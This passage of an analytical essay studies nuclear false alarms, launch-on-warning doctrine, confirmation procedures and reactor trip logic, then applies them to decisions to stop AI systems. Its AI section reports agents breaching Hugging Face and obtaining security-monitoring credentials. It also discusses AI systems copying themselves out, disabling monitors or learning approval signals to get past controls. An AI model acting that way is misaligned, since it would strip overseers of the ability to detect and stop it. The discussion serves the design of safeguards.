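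Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. That call led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off as a further precaution, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

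On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the alarm did not escalate to a threat assessment conference.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. In a memoir, the former defense secretary Robert Gates recounts that Colonel William Odom woke his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200 in a second call. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June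 1980. The hour and the figure of 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros, fit June better.

In all these computer failures, officers could check the false data against another source, because the satellites and the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four posts, bypassing NORAD's computers. But until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack. After that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data. NORAD also gained a display of what it was sending to the other posts. In 1985 testimony, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put the cost of the repairs, including new test facilities and management changes, at more than $16 million.

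Even the first step, putting forces on alert, carried some risk. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw US forces go on alert might do the same and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

A second sensor helps less when the first has detected something real. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.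 A satellite and a radar could both have correctly detected that launch, but their agreement would not have shown that it was an attack.

### Two terms with several meanings

*Launch on warning* here means retaliating with nuclear weapons when one type of sensor indicates an attack, before any warhead lands. *Launch under attack* means retaliating once two independent types of sensor indicate an attack, still before most warheads land.

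During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead (National Security Archive, 2019). But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the policy, describes launch under attack as a delayed response. Commanders with authority delegated in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction.

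Marsh distinguishes launch on warning from launch under attack by how confident NORAD is. Launch on warning needs only a low-confidence report that the sensor site has confirmed, while launch under attack needs high confidence, which requires two families of sensors and a predicted impact on friendly territory. Barrett and colleagues count only the families of sensors, one for launch on warning and two for launch under attack. Marsh wrote in 1985 that the United States had a policy of launch under attack but not of launch on warning, a distinction that would have meant nothing under the Joint Chiefs' definition.

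### How many minutes confirmation costs

Decision time starts when the evidence is strong enough to present to a leader and ends when an order could no longer produce a coordinated counter-attack. Barrett and colleagues use these figures, adapted from earlier research, for an attack on the United States. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the range in brackets.

| Attack by | One sensor type (launch on warning) | Two sensor types (launch under attack) |
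|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 20.25 minutes (15 to 25.5) | 15.25 minutes (8 to 22.5) |
| Submarine missiles | 3.25 minutes (0 to 5.5) | almost none (0 to 2.5) |

Waiting for a second sensor uses about a quarter of the available time in a land-based missile attack, which leaves enough time to think, but nearly all of it in a submarine attack. Marsh finds the same pattern by timing each step. The second detection comes 3 to 7 minutes after the system has evaluated the first, which leaves the president 14 to 21 minutes in a land-based attack and 0 to 3 minutes in a submarine attack.

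Even those 3 minutes may be optimistic. A 1981 Pentagon report put the time between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and strikes on the command system at 3.5 minutes. It found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. For such an attack, requiring two sensors would in practice mean absorbing the first strike.

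### Two estimates of accidental war

Marsh treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Six threat assessment conferences in six years is an average of one alarm a year. Under launch on warning, a single alarm that lasts long enough could start a war, so the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year. This is a lower limit because it assumes that the president retaliates every time.

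Under launch under attack, two false alarms on different types of sensor have to overlap for at least 3 minutes, the time Marsh allows for carrying out a launch order. For land-based missiles, the second alarm must then start within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the probability is:

P = 1 − e^(−27/525,600) ≈ 0.000051

Marsh converts this to an expected wait of at least 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the interval is 9 minutes and the expected wait is about 58,400 years.

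The ranking is convincing, but the size of the gap depends on the two alarms being independent. The errors in November 1979 and June 1980 arose in equipment that handled the data after it left the sensors, where one fault can imitate several sensors. The faulty chip produced false reports of both submarine-launched and land-based missiles. If only one alarm in 100 came from a fault that convincingly mimicked both types of sensor, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100.

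Barrett and colleagues build a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the events that would have to combine to cause it. In one branch, a false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader decides to launch. Probabilities multiply along a branch, and the branches add up:

yearly rate of accidental launch = sum over alarm types of (alarm rate × probability of each further step)

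The probability of at least one such launch in t years is then 1 − e^(−rate × t).

The model's inputs are partly data and partly judgement. It assumes that Russia's warning system works much like the American one, that alarm rates have stayed within their 1977–1983 range, and that both countries require two sensor types in calm times and one in a crisis. In the model, the chance of a crisis in any year is most likely 2% and at most 6%, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch on a serious false alarm in a crisis, so the model gives every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. For calm times it gives lower values more weight, with an average of one-third, because Russia's leaders did not launch during one such alarm in 1995.

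Short decision times matter because an alarm may still be unresolved when the time runs out. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve a display conference, the chance that it remains unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). At the most likely value of y, 3.5 minutes, about 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved with 20.25 minutes to decide, and about 40% with 3.25 minutes.

The model gives these annual probabilities that either country launches in response to a false alarm:

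| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first median corresponds to one accidental launch in about 110 years, a much higher rate than Marsh's figure for launch under attack. The rate is higher mainly because Barrett and colleagues assume officers can promote a single serious alarm, without requiring two independent alarms to coincide. They also include Russia and periods of crisis.

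The ranges are so wide that the model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting war. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the first median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one did so, it would fall to 0.5%. The number of false alarms stays the same in these cases, and the benefit comes entirely from having longer to recognise them as false. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time would also lower the median to about 0.5%.

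Reducing the number of false alarms helps less than one might expect, because the model uses the number of alarms officers have rejected so far to estimate how often they promote one. Fewer past alarms mean less evidence that officers reject them, so the estimated chance of promotion goes up.

### A lower standard of proof in a crisis

Blair, quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), reported that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (analysts' conclusions about an enemy's intentions and preparations). Positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards war, so a positive sign from one sensor could be enough to justify that assessment.

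NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors before an attack, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a positive sign of attack. Together, the two rules meant that international tension and a failed sensor could produce a high-confidence warning even though no instrument had detected a launch.

Each rule has some logic, since an attack is more likely in a crisis and an attacker has reason to blind the defender. But it is a mistake to count tension as another sensor, because tension can last for weeks without an attack, while radar rarely tracks incoming missiles unless missiles are coming. US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At the rates of 1977–1983, a crisis of that length would bring between 4 and 21 display conferences over possible threats, and in each one a false signal could combine with the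 tension.

### The US debate

Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, was an early opponent of launch on warning. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning under Kennedy, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1970 the arms negotiator Paul Nitze called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but accepted that vulnerable silos might force the country to adopt it.

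In the autumn of 1979, Odom objected to a launch-under-attack option that had just entered the US war plan. He argued that the warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack, and that the option was aimed partly at silos that Soviet missiles would already have left. A few weeks later, the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens.

Harold Brown, a physicist who became Carter's defense secretary, argued that if the United States could launch on unambiguous warning, a first strike would look risky and unattractive to Soviet planners because they could not count on destroying American missiles in their silos. He conceded that launching on warning was not a "sure tactic" and did not necessarily want it as doctrine, but as secretary he supported the option, which Odom wanted to cancel. The science adviser Richard Garwin also defended launch under attack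 as a way to strengthen deterrence.

Brown's argument requires only that an enemy believe the missiles might be launched before they are hit, while the critics worried about a president actually launching them. Several administrations therefore tried to keep the threat without committing themselves to launching. A directive from President Reagan stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain. It also required the forces to be ready to send up bombers on warning, since commanders could recall them. Keeping an enemy uncertain does not make the option safer at home, however. Blair recalls practising launch on warning a hundred times as a young officer, and a president in a crisis would have had a rehearsed plan and a few minutes to decide.

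The threshold rule from decision theory supports the critics as long as other forces would survive an attack. The needless intervention here is a nuclear war begun by mistake, while the loss from waiting is mainly the land-based missiles, because submarines could still retaliate. If losing those missiles were a tenth as bad as starting a war by mistake, a president should launch only when the probability of an attack exceeded about 91%. Analysts at the RAND Corporation reached a similar judgement in 1975. They wanted the United States to be able to launch in time, to deter an attack, but did not think the missiles' survival important enough to require launching. The threshold would be lower for a country whose only weapons were in silos, or if waiting meant losing all ability to give orders. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which was the defenders' main point.

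### What close calls cannot prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and had taken no irrevocable step. Five years later, GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the same false alarms. A near miss shows which safeguard failed and which held, but not how likely the second was to hold.

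Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable act. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees, arguing that the same errors might have had worse results if Soviet missile tests had been under way or relations had been more tense. Six alarms are too few to settle the point. Although none of the six threat assessments went further, the chance that the next one would lead to a missile attack conference could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues apply the same kind of test to 37 years without an accidental nuclear war and can rule out only annual probabilities above 8%. Also, none of the six alarms came during a crisis like that of 1962, when the standard of proof would have been lower.

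The record contains no false negatives either, because no attack occurred. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who correctly dismissed the stray data would have recognised a real attack that began with stray data. In June 1980, the officers disbelieved the displays partly because the missiles shown did not arrive in the expected pattern, but a real attacker might not follow that pattern either.

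## Nuclear procedures that waited for confirmed detonations

Soviet planners had less warning time than American ones and trusted their sensors less. According to several insiders, they therefore withheld the launch order until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, a signal that a faulty chip or sunlight could not easily produce. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the procedure from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories.

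### The Soviet two-step procedure

In the late 1960s, Soviet missile designers were promoting rival missiles and rival theories of how to use them. A government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the country plan to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Planners considered launch on warning at about the same time and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so the Soviet Union would keep much of its force even if leaders waited for an attack to land. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union also had no radars far beyond its borders. Satellites could later confirm an attack independently, but they did not give Soviet leaders more time to decide.

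Podvig describes these steps:

1. **Alarm.** The warning system detects a launch and grades it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Higher command centres assess the alarm, ending with the General Staff.
2. **Conference.** The General Staff's duty officer connects the political and military leaders over a secure network. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.
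3. **Preliminary command.** If the leaders agree, they use their "nuclear suitcases" to open the channels that carry a launch order. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out such an order. This command makes it possible but launches nothing.
4. **Confirmation.** The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. **Launch order.** The leaders can now order retaliation or decide against it. They might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

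This is a two-step trigger, and leaders could take the first step on fairly weak evidence because it was not an order to launch.

Waiting for confirmed detonations meant accepting a first strike. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Because they aimed to destroy so few targets, leaders were under little pressure to use their missiles before losing them.

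In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still arriving. Podvig calls this "launch from under attack", but unlike the American launch under attack, it still required a nuclear explosion first. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, wrote in notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) that the order could go out "only after first nuclear explosions" on the country's territory. Waiting for that confirmation meant that missiles would have to fly through the effects of the explosions, so engineers hardened them from the electronics to the outer skin. By Khromov's account, this cost about as much as building the hardened silos had a decade earlier.

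### Perimeter

The first warheads might also kill the people who had to give the order. Perimeter, a backup communication system for that case, used rockets to transmit launch orders to individual silos, bypassing the usual chain of command.

The preliminary command authorised at least one reserve command post to issue a launch order. Before doing so, the post had to confirm nuclear explosions, not just receive an alarm, and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

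Popular accounts describe a "Dead Hand", a machine that would launch the missiles by itself once the conditions were met. Podvig does not know how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had, but concludes that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode. The main evidence is a 1985 document quoted in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official for the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would have switched it on in a crisis and told the adversary they had done so. Belyakov would hardly have written this if the system had already existed, so the document is good evidence for the years up to 1985 but weaker evidence for later years.

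Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* calls Dead Hand an automated system and treats a false indication of attack within it as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a system that passes authority to one man with a launch button in a hidden bunker. Both descriptions allow a launch without the national leadership, but in the second, a person can still doubt the instruments. The physicist Frank von Hippel argued in Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) that even Dead Hand was less of a hair trigger than American launch on warning, because it required nuclear explosions before a launch.

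### Disagreement about Russia's posture

Other specialists see a greater readiness to launch early. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, wrote after the Cold War that the command and warning systems of the US and Russia were geared to launch on warning. IEER's *De-alerting Russian and US nuclear weapons* cites simulations in which Russia's leaders would have to order a strike to avoid losing their own weapons. Cartwright and Dvorkin (2015), who had headed US Strategic Command and the research institute of Russia's missile forces respectively, urged both countries to scrap launch on warning. Their request suggests that Russia had this option.

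Some of this disagreement comes from translation. Russian has separate terms for a strike before any warhead lands, a strike after the attack, and a strike while the attack is under way (*otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*). Writers often translate the last term as "launch on warning", although by Khromov's definition some warheads have already landed. The accounts also describe different periods, since Podvig's best sources concern the 1970s and 1980s and Blair was writing about post-Soviet Russia.

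The evidence for the Soviet procedure is credible but comes from few people. Podvig relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a command expert from the Soviet General Staff who also told Blair about Dead Hand, so Podvig's and Blair's accounts are not fully independent. Khromov is a second source. Podvig wrote in a 2022 article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that the Soviet Union would have launched nothing without actual detonations. But the 2025 paper acknowledges that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, though this would have been extremely risky. After the preliminary command, only policy and judgement required leaders to wait.

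Russia may since have changed that policy. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine lists "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions that permit nuclear use. The president approved a new version on 19 November 2024 (English translation: Russia Maritime Studies Institute, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation*, 2024). Podvig notes that it adds a massive launch of other air and space weapons to this condition, and that it does not explicitly require the attacking weapons to be nuclear. The wording clearly allows for launch on warning, but it may also be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. Russia's geography still leaves its leaders little time to respond. Outsiders do not know whether the actual launch procedure has changed.

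### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite command centre reported one American missile launch and then several more. The satellite system had formally entered service nine months earlier. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the picture from the satellite showed no missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported a false alarm. He also reasoned that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely and that a real one would involve many more missiles. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

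Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* gives the popular version, in which Petrov chose not to report the warning and may have saved the world. Podvig praises Petrov's judgement but thinks the popular version exaggerates the danger. The computer had apparently sent the alarm to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. At least three higher centres stood between Petrov and a decision, and one of them would probably have recognised the error. If they had all missed it, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would not have come.

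Earlier alarms support this view. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling anyone higher up. Command centres up to the General Staff received an alarm of a Chinese missile attack, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system mistook a missile path used for calibration for a real one. Neither event set off the launch procedure.

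There are good reasons to think the danger in 1983 was greater than Podvig suggests. Podvig acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and that the Soviet record is fragmentary. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) also emphasises that US-Soviet relations were very bad. In the same year, according to Barrett, Soviet leaders briefly believed a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear strike. In that climate even a preliminary command would have carried some risk, because it would have made a launch physically possible and given a reserve post conditional authority to order one. If the General Staff had also raised the forces' readiness, it could have dispersed mobile missiles, sent submarines to sea and loaded bombers with nuclear weapons, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations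 of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. American officers could have taken these moves for preparations to attack.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 began when a Russian radar detected a Black Brant XII rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice, and the rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. The next day, President Yeltsin told reporters that he had used the nuclear suitcase to confer with military leaders.

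Podvig doubts this. No well-informed and disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if Yeltsin did use it, no account claims that anyone issued the preliminary command. Podvig's version makes the event less alarming, but it also weakens the case that Russia's leaders showed restraint. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler count the 1995 alarm as evidence of that restraint in their fault-tree model. If the alarm never led the leaders to consider a launch, it reveals little about how they would behave if another alarm did.

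Both Podvig and the critics accept that Soviet operators distrusted their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. This prevented a false positive, but officers who are used to disbelieving the system may also disbelieve a genuine order, and the record contains no case that tests this.

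### The American bomb alarm

The United States also wanted to know whether bombs had gone off. On 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost all contact with NORAD and its three early-warning radar sites. Bomber crews started their engines because the silence could mean an attack or a breakdown. A bomber flying near Thule, a base and radar site in Greenland, then radioed that no attack had taken place. According to Phillips, the supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

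The Bomb Alarm System, which Western Union completed in 1962, could automatically confirm a nuclear attack but gave no advance warning of one. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, the network monitored about 100 military sites and cities, partly to help leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake.

A nuclear explosion produces a very short, intense flash, dims as its shock wave blocks the light, then brightens again. *Bomb Alarm System* (2022), an article in the technology newsletter Computers Are Bad, describes how the alarm's sensors looked for this double flash. The first pulse had to be about as bright as the sun and rise and fade within hundredths of a second, and another had to follow within a second. Three sensors stood in a circle around each site, 11 miles from its centre, which gave them time to send their message before the blast destroyed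 them. Each reported through a different control centre. Engineers tested the system with a live nuclear explosion in Nevada, and the alert appeared at the Pentagon.

A healthy sensor sent a constant tone, which appeared at command posts as a green light. The light turned yellow if the tone stopped and red if the sensor detected a double flash. In principle, an operator could tell a broken sensor from one that had detected nothing. During the November 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, all the affected alarms should have turned yellow, but two in different cities turned red because of circuit errors. The command centre of the civilian Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

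### The reported false detonation at Thule

On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs near the base at Thule. The bomber was secretly monitoring the radar site there, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”*. The crew abandoned the aircraft, which crashed on sea ice about 7.5 miles from the base. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the bombs' conventional explosives went off but caused no nuclear detonation.

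In 2002, Wentworth told a website on Cold War communications that the crash had also set off a false report of a nuclear explosion. Wentworth had heard this from a friend, by then dead, who had worked in the base's submarine cable building. According to this account, the aircraft hit the bomb alarm's cable, the United States received a detonation alert, and the Strategic Air Command believed for some time that Thule had been hit.

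The story is weak evidence. Wentworth names no document, and the friend had erased the only recordings of related phone calls. In the story, the aircraft struck a cable outside a building on the base, but officially it crashed miles away. The story also treats a seventh body as proof of an unauthorised passenger, whereas the State Department counts seven crew members, six of whom survived. The Air Force museum dates the alarm's operation to 1961–1967, before the crash, although Phillips lists it as still in use at Thule in 1968. A severed cable should have produced a yellow light. The 1965 power failure shows that a fault could produce a red one, so the story is not impossible, but no independent evidence supports it.

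Phillips, who draws on Scott Sagan's research, mentions a red alarm at Thule only as something that could have happened. Designers could not then rule out that an accident involving a bomb's explosives would cause a nuclear explosion. If that had happened at Thule, the base's radio would have gone dead, the bomber would have vanished and the bomb alarm would have turned red. All three would have pointed to an attack, even though the cause was an accident. A confirmed detonation is hard-to-fake evidence that a bomb has exploded, but it does not show who set it off or why.

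### A signal that accidents are unlikely to imitate

A history of weapons safety in the National Security Archive's collection opens its chapter on improved designs with the Thule crash. One effort to improve designs began in the early 1970s at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, where engineers wanted to make sure that a fire or short circuit could not produce the signal that readies a bomb for detonation. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) explains the result.

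The unique signal is a sequence of two kinds of event, A and B, such as long and short pulses. A rugged safety switch in the weapon compares each event in turn with a stored pattern, typically cut into steel teeth. Each correct event moves the switch forward one step, but a single wrong one locks it in a safe position. If the pattern has 24 events, a source choosing A or B at random would succeed about once in 17 million tries.

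But accidents are not random. The layout of a circuit board or a cable can make a damaged system repeat itself in ways that nobody can predict. Spray and Cooper therefore looked for patterns that would be hard to produce even if an accident favoured one kind of event, or if each event depended on the one before. Their formula gives these results for three patterns of 24 events:

| Pattern | Chance from a random source | Highest chance if each event can depend on the last |
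|---|---|---|
| 23 As, then one B | 1 in 17 million | about 1 in 60 |
| A and B alternating | 1 in 17 million | certain |
| Equal numbers of As and Bs, with all four possible pairs about equally common | 1 in 17 million | about 1 in 8 million |

A loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce the alternating pattern. The balanced pattern has no such obvious weakness, although Spray and Cooper warn that more complicated accidents could raise the odds of producing it.

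This design also means engineers have to trust fewer parts. The cables and computers between the input device and the switch can fail in any way, provided they pass on one event at a time and never store the whole pattern. By contrast, one faulty chip could turn NORAD's test messages in 1980 into attack warnings.

### How far the analogy carries over to AI

Soviet planners could wait because enough missiles would survive a first strike, and they had good reason to wait because nobody can recall a missile after launch. Waiting also gave up little protection. Retaliation cannot save a city that has already been hit. It protects mainly by deterring an attack, and a delayed response can still do that if the enemy expects it.

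Unlike nuclear retaliation, stopping an AI system is meant to prevent harm directly, so every hour of waiting can make the intervention less effective. Stopping a system is also usually reversible, since a developer can restart a paused training run from a saved copy or return a withdrawn model to service.

An AI system may also destroy the means of stopping it, by copying itself to outside machines or disabling the monitoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI could still shut them down, but an operator cannot count on being able to do so.

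Even a small chance of losing control greatly lowers the evidence needed to act. Suppose the harm done while waiting for confirmation equals that of 4 needless stops, and losing control would do as much harm as 1,000 needless stops. If the operator is certain to keep control, then under the threshold rule from decision theory, the operator should stop once the probability of danger reaches 20%. If there is a 10% chance of losing control during the wait, the expected harm from waiting rises from 4 to 104, and the threshold falls to about 1%.

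AI failures also have no equivalent of a nuclear explosion's double flash. The designers of the bomb alarm knew exactly what to detect, and their sensors could report an explosion within seconds. OpenAI did not confirm the Hugging Face breach until a week after it had ended. Some AI events are distinctive, such as finding a model's weights on an outsider's computer, but by then it is too late to prevent the theft.

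Parts of the nuclear procedures still apply to AI. The preliminary command suggests that a warning should trigger both closer checks and preparations to respond. A developer could move shutdown credentials out of an agent's reach, copy the logs to a separate machine and call in the people who can authorise a stop. The bomb alarm's constant tone suggests that monitors should report regularly, so that a disabled one is not mistaken for an all-clear. Sandia's ban on storing the unique signal's pattern along the line applies to human approval of dangerous actions. If an agent can find the approval code in a file, the code no longer shows that a person approved anything. However, the unique signal protects only against accidents. Its pattern is usually unclassified, and an AI system trying to get past a control could learn it.

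Petrov's case is also relevant to the design of AI monitors because he could compare the computer's verdict with the picture. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) imagine a future American technician who sees a machine-learning system's verdict but cannot inspect the raw data. Because attacks are so rare, such a system would almost always be right to report none, and its operators might come to trust it too much. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the related concern that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. A company that uses one model to watch another has the same problem unless its staff can read what the monitor read.

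Designers must also decide what happens if nobody can send the next command. Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, under which a president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The strike could still go ahead if the president died or lost contact. They acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning and then cut communications, though they think the delay and backup channels would help. The normal Soviet procedure had a safer default because losing contact was not enough to trigger a launch. For an AI agent on an ordinary task, the safe default is to stop unless someone renews its permission to run.

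That default could be dangerous where hospitals or power grids depend on the system. Operators can switch the software back on, but they cannot undo the harm to patients who lost treatment during a needless shutdown. If a working fallback exists, operators can switch to it on early evidence. Without one, a full stop needs stronger confirmation, and operators should first respond to a warning with narrower measures, such as taking away the system's power to act while keeping its readings available. If the system might disable its controls during the wait, waiting is dangerous too. The Soviet Union spent heavily on missiles and command posts that could still work if leaders waited for confirmed detonations. The equivalent for AI is to build manual backups and independent controls before anyone needs them.

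Sabotage or military force against another state's AI project is the closest parallel to the nuclear case. A government cannot undo a strike on a data centre, and a mistaken one could start a war. The target may have copies of the system elsewhere, so even a justified strike might not remove the danger. The evidence would often come from intelligence, which a rival can distort, and a confirmed accident in a foreign laboratory would not prove hostile intent, just as an explosion at Thule would not have. A warning could justify a call to the other government and defensive preparations at home, but force would require confirmation that is hard to fake. The argument for waiting weakens if the foreign system may soon be impossible to stop, but a government looking for a reason to strike would also find that claim the easiest to exaggerate.

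## Automatic stops and public warnings in other industries

A reactor that shuts down needlessly can usually restart within days, and a halted stock market can reopen within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a missile. Because false alarms do less harm at reactors and stock exchanges, operators there let their triggers fire more often, which leaves a better record of how well the triggers work.

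### Nuclear reactors

A reactor *trip*, or scram, pushes control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The protection system triggers a trip when a physical reading, such as pressure, water level or the flow of neutrons, crosses a fixed limit. Engineers set the limits well short of the point where the fuel would start to fail, so the system acts on direct measurements before the harm occurs.

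Typically, four separate channels measure each quantity, and the reactor trips if any two of them read past the limit. Under the *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, any one of the listed conditions is enough for a trip, so high pressure alone will shut the reactor down. Launch under attack was stricter, because it required two different kinds of sensor to agree.

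Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of signalling a false one, and that the channels fail independently. A two-of-four system fails to trip in an emergency only if at least three channels miss it, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million. It trips needlessly if at least two channels give false signals, which has a probability of about 6 × 0.01², or 0.06%.

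| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of failing to trip | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 0.06% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.06% | 4 in a million |
| 4 of 4 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two channels instead of one cuts needless trips to about a sixty-fifth, while failures to trip remain very rare. Requiring three would reduce needless trips much further, but a reactor that fails to shut down can do far more damage than one that shuts down needlessly.

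The fourth channel also makes repairs easier. If technicians bypass a broken channel, the reactor trips when two of the remaining three do, and the chances of a needless trip and of a failure to trip are each about 0.03%. If they set the broken channel to "tripped" instead, any one of the other three can shut the reactor down. The chance of a needless trip then rises to about 3%, and the chance of a failure to trip falls to one in a million.

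Shared faults can undo much of this protection. If one fault disabled all four channels in 1 of every 100,000 emergencies, the chance of failing to trip would rise from 4 to 14 in a million. A trip can also fail after the channels have voted for it. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey correctly signaled a trip, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a manual trip at almost the same moment.

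The manual switch worked because it also used a second mechanism for opening the breakers, which the automatic signal did not use at the time. *Issue 115*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists that mechanism as one of two forms of diversity in reactors of this make, along with the use of different measured quantities to detect the same emergency.

Shared faults can also cause needless trips. The NRC warns in guidance to its staff that a hidden software defect can set off a safety function when it isn't needed. Idaho National Laboratory found that trips of the protection system were the second most common source of reactor trips, after problems with feedwater, the water a plant turns into steam. One of its proposals is to lower the reactor's power automatically when a feedwater pump fails, which could prevent some full trips without loosening the limits that protect the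 core.

### Stock market halts

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares once an index has fallen by a set percentage since the previous day's close. The trigger is a lagging indicator of investors' losses, but it is meant to come before the worse problem of a market breakdown, in which sellers can no longer find buyers.

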